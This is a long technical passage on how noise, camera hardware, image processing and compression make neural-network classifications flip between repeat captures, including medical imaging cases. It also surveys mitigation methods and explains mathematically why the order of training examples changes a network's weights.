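Sun and Lampert found milder effects. To detect unusual operating conditions from a network's confidence scores alone, they compared the distribution of scores on a batch of images with a reference distribution from normal operation. They added noise to 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of objects, and tested five networks. When the noise had a standard deviation of 5 levels, their method could not distinguish the scores of VGG19 and NASNetAlarge from normal, even in large batches. Noise of 10 levels was also almost undetectable for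 NASNetAlarge. For comparison, the hypothetical 8-bit camera described earlier had noise of 1.6 levels in its brightest pixels, though a camera that amplifies a dark scene can have far more.

The two studies' results probably differ for more than one reason. Similar bird species are likely to have smaller margins than ImageNet's categories, many of which look quite different. The studies also measured different things. If noise raises one image's score and lowers another's, the distribution of scores over the batch may stay the same even though both decisions have changed. Sun and Lampert's result therefore rules out a large systematic shift in confidence for these two networks but provides little evidence about how often individual decisions flip. All these networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the figures are not estimates for current classifiers.

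How much noise shifts the output also depends on whether the designers expected it. Chen and Perona (2016), in *Seeing into Darkness*, built a network for very low light that adjusts its first layer to the exposure time. It keeps collecting photons until the odds in favor of one answer pass a threshold, so difficult images get longer exposures. In simulations with standard datasets, it classified images about as well as conventional systems while using less than 0.1% as many photons.

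### Current vision-language models

Recent tests mostly concern vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models with openly available weights. They applied 49 kinds of corruption, most at three strengths, to the images in two multiple-choice tests. The main comparison covers nine of the models.

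The weakest setting of Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of about 5 levels out of 255, had no measurable effect on MMBench, a test that relies heavily on the images. Accuracy even rose slightly, but by no more than 0.2 points, which is less than two of the 869 questions. Shot noise did more damage. The following table gives the average loss of accuracy on MMBench, in percentage points, for two families of models at low, middle and high strength:

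| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
| Glass blur (displaces pixels locally) | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |

The shot noise in these tests is strong. If the benchmark's strength parameter is the mean photon count of a white pixel, as is common in such tests, the three settings correspond to 25, 10 and 5 photons, or 20%, 32% and 45% noise in the brightest parts of the image, far more than in a daylight photograph. Even so, the strongest shot noise reduced accuracy far less than the strongest upsampling did. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are sensitive to displaced detail because they cut images into small patches before processing them. A change in the resizing software may therefore be a greater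 risk to an owner than sensor noise, although the strongest upsampling is also an extreme setting.

The models' size did not predict their robustness. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, lost 12.9 points under the strongest shot noise. This was more than twice the average loss of the Qwen models, two of which are smaller than Gemma 3.

Saxena and colleagues also counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Averaged over all corruptions at low strength, 1.79% of the MMBench answers became wrong and 1.05% became right. Accuracy therefore fell by 0.74 points, though 2.84% of the answers switched between right and wrong. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of specialist knowledge, 2.16% became wrong and 1.74% became right, a total about nine times the fall in accuracy. These counts exclude changes from one wrong answer to another.

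Models appear robust on MMMU-Pro partly because they can answer some of its questions without the image. Removing the images lowered the models' scores by an average of 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. When an answer hardly depends on the image, the gradient is small, so noise has little effect. An owner who tests a vision-language model with noisy images should therefore test it without images first.

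Studies disagree about which corruptions matter. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, found that JPEG compression and motion blur greatly reduced performance, whereas JPEG compression had almost no effect in Saxena and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Velayuthan and Tavakkoli's tests included image captioning, which they scored partly on wording. A disturbance too small to change a model's choice among fixed options can still change the wording of a caption.

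*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets contain many corrupted images. It therefore focused on corruptions that affect the models more, including Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. It measured robustness at three stages of processing and found that the final response was the most robust. This fits the role of the margin, since noise can change a network's internal values considerably before it changes the answer.

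None of these benchmarks directly measures how often two captures disagree. Saxena and colleagues drew the noise once for each image and strength, so their figures compare a clean image with one noisy version. Two noisy versions can disagree only if at least one of them differs from the clean decision, so the flip rate can be at most twice the share of decisions that a single noisy version changes. It can also be close to zero, if the noise shifts the margin so far that all noisy versions get the same new answer. One more run, with the noise drawn again for each image, would distinguish the two cases.

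## Testing a deployed network with repeated captures

A simulation includes only the noise that the tester programs into it. Real captures also differ because of automatic exposure, frame merging, flickering light and small movements, so measuring a system's flip rate requires photographing the same scenes repeatedly. For their 2021 paper *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart with a Samsung Galaxy S10 that nobody touched between shots. The photos looked identical, but MobileNetV2, a small image classifier designed for phones, labeled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

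### Designing the test

The tester first freezes the network's weights, so only the input can change the decision. If the network runs on the owner's hardware, this means keeping the same file, but the provider of a hosted model can change it without notice. Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, had the vision-language model gemini-2.5-flash rate street photographs on scales from 0 to 10. Identical requests gave ratings that differed by an average of 0.01 points within one batch, but by 0.58 points between that batch and a later one. A tester of a hosted model should therefore complete each comparison in one session, and resend some stored images in every session to check whether the model has changed.

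Next, the tester draws scenes at random from those the system handles in service and captures each one several times. Changing one factor at a time shows where the flips come from:

| Factor | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Moment | Time of the capture | Scene, camera, settings, software |
| Device | Camera or phone | Scene, lighting, position, software |
| Processing | Program that converts the raw file | Raw file |
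| Compression | File format or quality | Converted image |
| Computer | Machine that runs the network | Image file |

The last three comparisons start from a single stored capture, so they exclude sensor noise. The comparison between computers also gives the baseline for rounding error.

The lighting may drift while devices are being compared. *Effect of Camera Choice on Image-Classification Inference* (Brown, Nguyen and Raj, 2024) tested all six of its webcams on each combination of object, distance and background, in a new random order each time, so a slow change in the room's light could not look like a difference between cameras.

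For each comparison, the tester reports the flip rate, the accuracy under each condition, and the limits of agreement for the margin or another numerical output:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences between two captures are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie within these limits. For a margin with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.71 and the limits are about ±1.4. If one capture has a margin above 1.4, the prediction will therefore rarely flip on a second capture.

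Many testers photograph prints or screens, which lets them cover thousands of objects cheaply, but the results can depend heavily on the setup. For *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 ImageNet pictures and photographed them under five light levels. With automatic exposure, 12 network configurations averaged 54% accuracy when the prints were small and the lens was set to a wide angle, and 88% with larger prints and more zoom.

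The setup even affected which method did better. On the same 20 pictures in an existing benchmark, a method that picks the exposure to suit the network beat automatic exposure by 49% to 28%, but it did slightly worse than automatic exposure in all four of Yuan and colleagues' own setups. A flip rate measured on a screen may also be specific to that screen, so a tester should include real scenes from the place where the system will work.

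### How many pairs to capture

If a share r of all pairs flips and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in n pairs is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%, so a tester who sees no flips in 300 pairs can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When n pairs produce no flips, the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 pairs without a flip. One flip in 300 pairs raises the limit to 1.6%, and three flips raise it to 2.6%.

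Independent pairs must come from different scenes. Twenty-five captures of one scene can be combined into 300 pairs, but these provide information only about that scene. Suppose that 3% of scenes are so close to a decision boundary that they flip in half of all pairs, and the rest never flip. The true flip rate is then 1.5%, but a test with ten scenes has a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of including no unstable scenes, however many captures the tester takes. Testing one pair from each of 300 scenes is much better. Extra captures of each scene help identify which scenes are unstable.

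Scenes captured in the same session can also share errors, for instance because of the weather. Tan found that changes in two streets' ratings between visits had a correlation of 0.06 if the same two photography campaigns covered both streets, and zero otherwise. Even such a small correlation matters in a large group. By a standard formula, n pairs in groups of m, with a correlation c within each group, contain as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent pairs. If flips had a correlation of 0.06, 300 pairs captured in six sessions of 50 would be equivalent to only 76 independent pairs, and the upper limit would be about 4% instead of 1%. Spreading the captures over more days reduces this problem.

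### Five phones and one network

Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, and models from LG, HTC and Motorola) in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. An app on each phone requested a picture from a server and photographed it when it appeared. The researchers repeated this from five angles and collected 68,125 photos. They ran all the photos through one MobileNetV2 with fixed weights and checked the labels by hand, accepting both "wine bottle" and "red wine" for a bottle of red wine.

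Accuracy was similar for all phones, between 59% and 64%. However, 14% to 17% of the pictures got a correct label on at least one phone and a wrong label on at least one other. With accuracies of 59% and 64%, this share could have been as low as 5%.

Cidon and colleagues call this share instability:

instability = (pictures with at least one right and at least one wrong label) / (all pictures)

It differs from a flip rate in two ways. First, it doesn't count disagreements between two wrong answers. If the network labels one phone's photo of a purse "pillow" and another's "stethoscope", the picture counts as stable. The network was wrong on roughly 40% of the photos, so the share of pictures with differing labels may be well above 17%.

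Second, instability rises with the number of phones because each additional phone adds another chance of disagreement, whereas a flip rate compares only two captures. Five phones form ten pairs. Four of these pairs disagree if one phone differs from the other four, and six disagree if the phones split two against three. An instability of 14% to 17% therefore means that, for an average pair of phones, one phone's label was right and the other's was wrong on about 6% to 10% of the pictures.

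The network's outputs also differed between photos from the same phone, though much less often than between photos from different phones. The same-phone photos were taken from different angles, so they do not isolate sensor noise either.

The unstable pictures mostly had low confidence scores, which were nearly the same for right and wrong labels. One would expect this if their margins were small. But a noticeable group of pictures had very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another.

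### Processing, compression and decoding

To find the causes, Cidon and colleagues varied one step at a time. For the steps before the network, they used raw photos from the Samsung and the iPhone, the only two phones that could save them. The last column below gives the instability:

| What varied | Accuracy | Right in one condition, wrong in another |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality: 100, 85 or 50 | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
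| File format: JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.66% |
| Raw converter: ImageMagick or Photoshop | 54.75% and 49.96% | 14.11% |
| Phone running the network, same JPEG files | not reported | 0.64% |
| Phone running the network, same PNG files | not reported | none |

The two raw converters had the largest effect, although this row compares only two conditions. Their accuracies differ by 4.79 points, so the 14.11% is made up of about 9.5% of photos that were right only with ImageMagick and 4.7% that were right only with Photoshop. Switching from Photoshop to ImageMagick would therefore still have introduced errors on almost one photo in twenty. The converters stood in for the phones' own image signal processors, which the researchers could not access, and two real processors may differ more or less than these two programs.

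The highest JPEG compression gave the highest accuracy, by half a point, even though changing the quality setting made 7.6% of the photos unstable. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that compression was harmless. The effects in the table also overlap, since a photo with a small margin can flip for several reasons, so adding the percentages would overstate the total.

For the last two rows, the researchers tested a different set of five phones on stored images. Two of the phones, from Huawei and Xiaomi, gave slightly different results from the other three. Checksums of the decoded pixels showed that these two had decoded the JPEG files differently. With PNG files, which every decoder should turn into the same pixels, all five phones agreed on every image. The phones' processors and operating systems therefore caused no measurable instability of their own, which fits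 the earlier finding that rounding rarely changes the labels of image classifiers.

### Newer paired-camera tests

The webcam test by Brown and colleagues used 4,650 photos of five drinking vessels and one fixed network, ResNet-18. The network's top answer could change between webcams with similar fields of view, especially when the background was cluttered. The webcam mattered most when the network gave similar probabilities to related categories such as "cup" and "coffee mug", which again suggests that the top answer changes more easily when the margin between categories is small.

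Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to compare or classify. Many current vision systems build on them. For their PairCams dataset, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier.

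Each encoder received one photo of a pair and had to find the other among photos of different things. All 47 did worse when those other photos came from the same type of camera as the query. At least one encoder fell from nearly perfect to below 85%, because its outputs for different objects photographed with the same type of camera were often more similar than its outputs for the same object photographed with both types. CLIP and related encoders, which learn by matching images with captions, were the most sensitive. These results show that the camera affects the numbers an encoder passes to a classifier, but they don't measure how often the classifier's decision flips, because the classifier may ignore the affected numbers.

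Ramos and colleagues also found that changing the compression or sharpening of all the reference images hardly affected classification. Accuracy changed considerably, however, when the processing varied by category, for example when only the wrong categories shared the test image's compression setting. This is a risk when assembling a training set, because if one factory camera took most of the pictures of faulty parts, a network may associate that camera with faults.

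Tan's street ratings are a larger repeated-capture test, this time of a vision-language model. Gemini-2.5-flash rated 4,648 pairs of Google Street View photos from 435 places in five American cities. Annotators had found no major redevelopment at any of these places. The model rated each photo on twelve qualities, such as safety, wealth and greenery. Ratings differed by an average of 0.80 points per quality between two photos of the same place, and by 1.19 points between different places in the same city. Using a new photo of the same place therefore changed the ratings about two thirds as much as switching to another place in that city.

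The photos in a pair were typically more than a year apart, so the 0.80 points include the effects of changes in weather, traffic and leaves on the trees. In controlled comparisons, saving the same photo at JPEG quality 88 instead of 92, which makes no visible difference, shifted the ratings by 0.52 points, and asking the twelve questions in a different order shifted them by 0.53. Saxena and colleagues found almost no effect of JPEG compression in multiple-choice tests, perhaps because these have far fewer boundaries for a small disturbance to cross than a scale from 0 to 10.

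### Repeat images of patients

Medical researchers often have several images of a patient from one visit, because staff take spares. Parham, Egemen and colleagues (2023), in *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping*, had nurses in Lusaka take three smartphone photos of each woman's cervix. A network classified each photo as normal, indeterminate or precancer (which included cancer). The results for the first two photos of 920 women were:

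| First photo | Second photo: normal | Second photo: indeterminate | Second photo: precancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 377 | 67 | 15 |
| Indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 |
| Precancer | 8 | 19 | 170 |

The result was the same for 722 women (79%) and changed for the other 198. Most changes were to or from "indeterminate". Only 23 women (2.5%) switched between normal and precancer, but for them the choice of photo could have determined whether they appeared to need treatment. The weighted kappa was 0.72. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The weighted version counts large changes of category more heavily than small ones.

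Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022) report an extreme case from another set of cervical images in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*. A network gave two photos of the same precancerous cervix, taken at the same visit, precancer scores of 0.01 and 0.98. Both scores look highly confident, so neither would have alerted a doctor to the problem. For 23% of patients, the classification from their two-category network changed from one photo to another.

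CT scans give a more controlled comparison because the machine, the settings and the patient's position can stay nearly the same. In *Deep learning for lung cancer prognostication*, Hosny, Parmar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict whether lung cancer patients would survive for two years. They tested it on 32 patients who each had two scans within 15 minutes. The two sets of predictions had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.91, which the researchers describe as high stability. They do not report how many patients moved between the low-risk and high-risk groups.

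*Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans* (Bunk, Bruins Slot and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used pairs of scans taken an average of 85 days apart from 1,436 participants in NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian screening trial. Software from Siemens Healthineers, which employs some of the researchers, measured calcium in the coronary arteries, emphysema (damaged lung tissue), the width of the aorta and the density of the vertebrae. The measurements were consistent by the usual standard, with ICCs of 0.931 for calcium and 0.942 for emphysema. But when the researchers sorted the same measurements into four grades of severity, the calcium grade changed between scans for 27.4% of participants and the emphysema grade for 17.7%. Of these changes, 99% were by one grade.

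These figures are slightly favorable because the researchers checked suspicious measurements and excluded 0.5% to 6.6% of the pairs, depending on the measurement. But the scanners were old, and some patients may really have changed in 85 days, which could have made the figures look worse.

### How steady measurements produce unstable decisions

The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between patients:

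ICC = (variance between patients) / (variance between patients + variance between repeats)

A high ICC therefore means that repeats differ little compared with the spread of the whole group. Whether a patient's decision changes between repeats depends on how much the repeats differ compared with the patient's distance from the nearest threshold, and almost any group includes some patients close to a threshold. The ICC also rises with the variation between patients. If repeats have a standard deviation of 1 and patients a standard deviation of 3, the ICC is 0.90. In a more varied group with a standard deviation of 10, the same equipment has an ICC of 0.99, although the decision for a patient near the threshold is just as likely to change.

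If the measurements follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, the share of patients who end up on different sides of it has a simple formula:

share that flips = arccos(ICC)/π

For an ICC of 0.91 this is 13.6%, and even for 0.99 it is 4.5%. Hosny and colleagues split their risk groups at a median, so under these assumptions about four of their 32 patients would have changed groups between two scans taken within 15 minutes.

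The calcium measurements had three thresholds, at 0, 100 and 300 cubic millimeters, and more thresholds mean more changes of grade. Bunk and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for the threshold at 100 alone. About 45% of participants were above that threshold on both scans, so the kappa implies that about 8% of participants crossed it between scans. The other changes of grade, which affected roughly 19% of participants, must have come from the thresholds at 0 and 300.

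A rare finding can be unreliable even when overall agreement is excellent. In the same study, 97.6% of the 1,427 participants stayed on the same side of the 45-millimeter threshold for a widened aorta, and 34 changed sides. But only about 60 people (4.2%) were above the threshold on the first scan and about 51 (3.6%) on the second, so only about 38 were above it both times. More than a third of the people with a widened aorta on the first scan therefore did not have one on the second. An owner should report the flip rate separately for positive cases, since these are usually the ones that lead to action.

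### Fixing the capture pipeline

An owner can reduce flips without retraining the network by using the same camera model, raw converter, file format and decoder everywhere, although shot noise remains. Cidon and colleagues converted raw photos from their Samsung and iPhone with the same program instead of using each phone's own JPEG files. This reduced instability by only 11.5% in relative terms, possibly because the phones had already processed the supposedly raw files.

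Matching the framing of different cameras can help much more. Tan rendered each of 40 panoramas as two images, as if taken by different cameras, and asked the model whether the street had physically changed between them. The model reported a change for 23 of the 40, although both images came from the same panorama. After software converted both images to the same field of view, the model reported only two changes.

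Locking the exposure makes captures more alike but may produce worse images when the light changes. In the print experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the best single manual setting had an accuracy within 1.3 points of automatic exposure in all four setups, and was slightly better in two of them. But the researchers identified that setting from the results, so an owner who has to choose one in advance may get lower accuracy.

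### Averaging several captures

Averaging k captures divides independent noise by √k, so averaging four captures halves the overall flip rate and averaging sixteen quarters it. The owner can average the images, which blurs anything that moves, or average the network's scores, which requires running it k times. Both take longer than a single capture.

Averaging does not remove errors that the captures share. If the errors have a correlation c, averaging k captures reduces the variance of the margin to (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of its single-capture value. For c = 0.5, averaging four captures reduces the standard deviation by 21%, and no number of captures can reduce it by more than 29%. Frames from one burst may share the same exposure error or reflection, so captures taken minutes apart are better than consecutive frames if the scene allows it.

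Tan observed a limit of this kind when averaging ratings over different orders of the questions. In a sample of 200 places, averaging over four orders reduced the difference between the ratings of two photos of the same place from 0.84 to 0.67 points. More orders would not have reduced it below about 0.6, because the rest came from the photos themselves.

### Training with noise and stability training

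Training a network on noisy copies of its images teaches it to give the right answer despite the noise. Stability training goes further and penalizes the network if its output for a noisy copy differs from its output for the original. Cidon and colleagues used the loss

L = L₀ + α L_s

where L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, L_s measures the difference between the two outputs, and α sets how much that difference matters. They tried two versions of L_s. One compares the predicted probabilities, and the other compares the embeddings, the values that enter the network's last layer.

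They fine-tuned MobileNetV2, meaning that they continued its training, on their Samsung photos and then measured the instability between Samsung and iPhone photos:

| Second image in each training pair | Comparing embeddings | Comparing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone photo of the same picture | 3.91% | 6.32% |
| One of 10 iPhone photos per category | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| Copy with random changes in color, contrast and compression | 5.12% | 4.52% |
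| Copy with Gaussian noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |

Cidon and colleagues say that their methods reduce instability by about 75%. This figure seems to be relative to the original network, since a 75% fall to 3.91% implies a starting value of about 15.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on photos of the five categories accounts for most of that improvement. Stability training itself reduces instability from 7.22% to 3.91%, a fall of 46%.

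Even this gain is based on few images. All the percentages in the table are close to multiples of 1/332, so the test set probably contained 332 pictures. The best method would then have reduced the number of unstable pictures from 24 to 13, and the difference between 3.91% and 4.22% would be a single picture. The best result also came from training on photos from both phones in the test, so it does not show how the network would perform with a third phone. The results with simulated distortions are a better guide to that case because that training needs no photos from the second phone. Stability training also raised accuracy slightly.

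A network may need a few training images from a new device before it works well on that device. The network in the Zambian study had been trained on more than 150,000 cervical images, but it was initially little better than guessing on photos from the new smartphone. Parham and colleagues then added images from local women to its training data, which was enough with forty women per category but not with twenty. Ramos and colleagues found that a CLIP-type encoder retained fewer traces of the camera and the processing when it was trained with strong random alterations of the images.

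All these methods change the weights. The new network's outputs may flip less often but still differ from the old network's in many cases, so the owner has to treat the new network as an update.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step so that the network does not rely too much on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs the same image through the network many times with different units off, and averages the predictions.

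Lemay and colleagues tested it on four medical tasks. The table shows how often the category changed between images of the same patient from one visit, for the networks with three or more separate categories:

| Task | Ordinary network | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis, 5 grades | 25% | 10% |
| Cervical screening, 3 classes | 38% | 24% |
| Breast density, 4 classes | 54% | 45% |
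| Retinopathy of prematurity (an eye disease), 3 classes | 23% | 23% |

Across all the classification networks in the study, the rate fell by an average of 7 percentage points and the limits of agreement narrowed by 16. Accuracy usually rose too, for example from 47% to 52% in the cervical task. The knee task showed the largest improvement in the table, but it is the least relevant to sensor noise because the second knee image was a mirrored copy of the first.

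The improvement was greatest near the boundaries between categories. Ordinary training rewards confident answers, so a network tends to jump from one confident answer to another where an intermediate score would be more accurate. Averaging many predictions makes these jumps less abrupt. For networks that predicted severity as a single number, the rate of changed categories fell from 31% to 19% in the cervical task but rose from 16% to 47% in the eye disease task.

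Using more than about 20 runs per image brought no further gain, so the method takes up to 20 times as much computation as a single run. The network also has to be trained with dropout, which already accounted for part of the improvement. If the system drops a different random set of units for each request, the same file can get different scores, and an owner who needs bit-identical output has to fix the seed.

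### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of one capture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. It comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the added noise has a standard deviation s and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer, no change to the image shorter than

R = s Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ in the flip formula.

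This guarantee is usually too weak to cover sensor noise. In the earlier example of a 224 × 224 color image with noise of 1.3 levels per value, the distance between two captures is about 1.3 × √2 × √150,528, or 713 levels. If the network gives the same answer for 99% of copies with added noise of 64 levels, which makes an image very grainy, the result is guaranteed only up to a distance of 64 × 2.33, or 149 levels. The decision may well stay the same at 713 levels, because sensor noise has a random direction and the guarantee covers even the worst one, but the formula does not prove it.

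Smoothing may not reduce flips either. If the margin responds linearly to noise, the added noise raises the margin as often as it lowers it, so most of the noisy copies get the same answer as the original capture. Smoothing can help only where the network's response is irregular. It also needs hundreds or thousands of runs per image and a network that stays accurate under heavy noise. For an owner concerned with sensor noise rather than deliberate attacks, averaging real captures is usually a better use of the same computation.

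### Abstaining near a boundary

A system can also withhold a decision when the margin is between −t and t, and pass the case to a person or request another capture. Contradictory answers then become rare, because noise has to move the margin from above t to below −t, or the reverse. For a case exactly on the boundary, with σ = 0.5, two captures disagree half the time without this rule, but give opposite answers in only about 0.1% of pairs with t = 1.

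Abstaining leaves some cases without an answer, so if 10% of cases have a margin below 1, a person has to review about one case in ten. In Zambia, the "indeterminate" class had a similar role, and the network assigned it to 29% of the first photos. Abstaining also creates new boundaries at t and −t, where the network may abstain on one capture of a case but not on another. Of the 198 Zambian results that changed, 175 moved into or out of the indeterminate class. These changes do less harm than a switch between normal and precancer only if the clinic has a safe procedure for indeterminate results.

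Some applications can show several answers instead of one. When Cidon and colleagues counted a photo as correctly classified if the right label was among the network's top three, instability fell by about 30%. Showing several answers may suit a search tool, whose user can pick from a list, but not a machine that has to accept or reject a part.

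## Why the order of training examples changes the network

Retraining changes a network's weights even if the data stay the same, partly because a new shuffle seed presents the examples in a new order. An ideal learner would not be affected. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible explanation θ of the data, called the prior, and multiplies it by the probability that θ gives to each observation:

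p(θ given x₁, …, x_n) ∝ p(θ) × p(x₁ given θ) × … × p(x_n given θ)

A Bayesian learner multiplies its prior by the likelihood of each example, and the product is the same in any order. After three heads and one tail, its estimate of a coin's bias is the same whether the tail came first or last. This requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally probable to begin with. Daily share prices are not exchangeable, so a Bayesian learner should take their order into account.

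Each step of gradient descent depends on the weights produced by the previous steps. Suppose a network with a single weight θ learns the average of a series of numbers, with the loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x. If the learning rate is 1/n for the n-th number, θ always equals the average of the numbers seen so far, regardless of their order. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, each new number moves θ a tenth of the way toward that number, so order matters, and a number from 20 steps ago has 12% as much influence as the latest one. The 1/n rule works here because every example's loss has the same curvature, which is not true of a real network.

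### The order gap after two steps

Let A and B be two batches or two datasets. At the starting weights θ₀, their losses have the gradients g_A and g_B and the Hessians H_A and H_B, the matrices of second derivatives with respect to the weights. A step on A leads to θ₀ − ηg_A. At that point, B's gradient is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. A step on B from there gives

θ_AB = θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A + O(η³)

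where O(η³) stands for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the learning rate. The opposite order gives the same expression with A and B exchanged:

θ_BA = θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B + O(η³)

The terms in η are identical, and subtraction removes them. The order gap is therefore

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³)

The expression in parentheses is called a Lie bracket. The first step changes the weights at which the second example's gradient is computed, so that gradient changes by the curvature of the second example's loss times the first step. The bracket is the difference between this change when B goes second and when A goes second.

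If the bracket is zero everywhere, the order makes no difference in the limit of small steps. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) points out that only the amount of training on each dataset would then matter, so an engineer could train on whole datasets one after another. There is no reason to expect the bracket to be zero everywhere for a real network.

In *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, Dherin (2023) derived the bracket by looking for a smooth path through the points that two successive training steps reach. The path descends the sum of the two losses and tends toward flat regions, but a term proportional to the bracket can pull it away from them. Dherin argued that the bracket is probably close to zero for two batches from the same task and large when the data change sharply. The paper contains no experiments.

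The order gap is a difference in weights, not in decisions. Like sensor noise, it mainly changes decisions with small margins.

### Two parabolas

The effect is easy to calculate for a network with one weight. Let A's loss be ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and B's loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A multiplies θ by 0.9, and a step on B moves it a tenth of the way to 1. One step on each gives

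- A then B: 0.81θ₀ + 0.10
- B then A: 0.81θ₀ + 0.09

The gap is 0.01 for any starting point. The formula gives the same result, since both curvatures are 1 and the bracket is θ₀ − (θ₀ − 1) = 1. After k steps on one dataset and then k on the other, the order gap is

(1 − 0.9^k)²

The final weights from the two orders differ by 0.01 for k = 1, 0.42 for k = 10 and 0.99 for k = 50. After 50 steps on each dataset, the first dataset has almost no effect on the weight, which is about 0.995 if B came last and 0.005 if A came last.

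Now suppose that training always takes 100 steps, 50 on each dataset, but switches between them at different intervals:

| Steps before each switch | Order gap after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

Reshuffling and training on one dataset after another are therefore two ends of one scale. A random shuffle belongs near the top of the table. Over all possible orders of the 100 steps, the final weight has a mean of 0.5, the best compromise between A and B, and a standard deviation of 0.10. Poorly shuffled data, such as a file sorted by customer that the training program shuffles only within small sections, fall in between.

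A lower learning rate reduces the variation between random shuffles but doesn't help when the examples are grouped. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the standard deviation over random shuffles falls from 0.10 to 0.03. Training for 500 steps on A and then 500 on B still gives an order gap of 0.99, because the smaller steps cover the same distance in total.

The example is simpler than a real network. Its curvature is the same everywhere, so the formula for one step on each dataset is exact. In a real network, the gradients and Hessians change during training, so a bracket calculated at the start gradually becomes less accurate. Each loss in the example also has only one lowest point, so training both versions on the same data afterwards would bring them back together, with the gap shrinking by a tenth at every step. A real network's loss has many low points, and a small early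 difference can lead two runs to different ones, where more training does not bring them back together. However, A and B always conflict in the example because they favour different values of the same weight, whereas training a network with millions of weights may find values that suit both.

### What momentum and Adam add

Few engineers train large networks with plain gradient descent. Many use momentum, which replaces the latest gradient g with a running average m of recent gradients:

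m_new = β m_old + (1 − β) g

θ_new = θ_old − η m_new

The constant β is often 0.9. A gradient then affects the weights a little at a time over many steps. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculated how much of it has arrived by the end of a series of K steps. For the gradient from step r, the share is

1 − β^(K − r + 1)

With β = 0.9 and K = 16, this weight is 0.815 for the first gradient and 0.100 for the last. Reordering the batches therefore changes how much each batch contributes, even if the steps are so small that the gradients hardly change. The terms in η no longer cancel, so the order gap is proportional to η instead of η².

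In the two-parabola example, plain gradient descent has an order gap of 0.00006 with a learning rate of 0.001 and eight steps on each dataset. Momentum increases the gap to about 0.003 and reverses its direction. Plain gradient descent leaves the weight closer to the dataset that came last. With momentum, most of the effect of that dataset's gradients has not yet reached the weight after 16 steps, though it would if training continued. The calculation therefore applies to a short stretch of training, and Sweeney notes that repeated reshuffling can average out the effect over many such stretches.

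Adam, another common method, also divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradients. The same gradient therefore causes a larger step after a series of small gradients than after a series of large ones. Earlier gradients affect step size in the same way in AdamW, a variant that shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

To isolate the effect of order, Sweeney repeatedly restarted training from one saved state with bit-identical arithmetic, changing only the order of the batches. The variance of the results scaled with the learning rate to the power of 4.00 for plain gradient descent, 2.00 for momentum and 1.83 for AdamW. Halving the learning rate therefore reduced the standard deviation to a quarter for plain gradient descent, but only to about half for the other two. When Sweeney lengthened the optimizer's memory in inverse proportion to the learning rate,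 the variance fell about as fast as with plain gradient descent.

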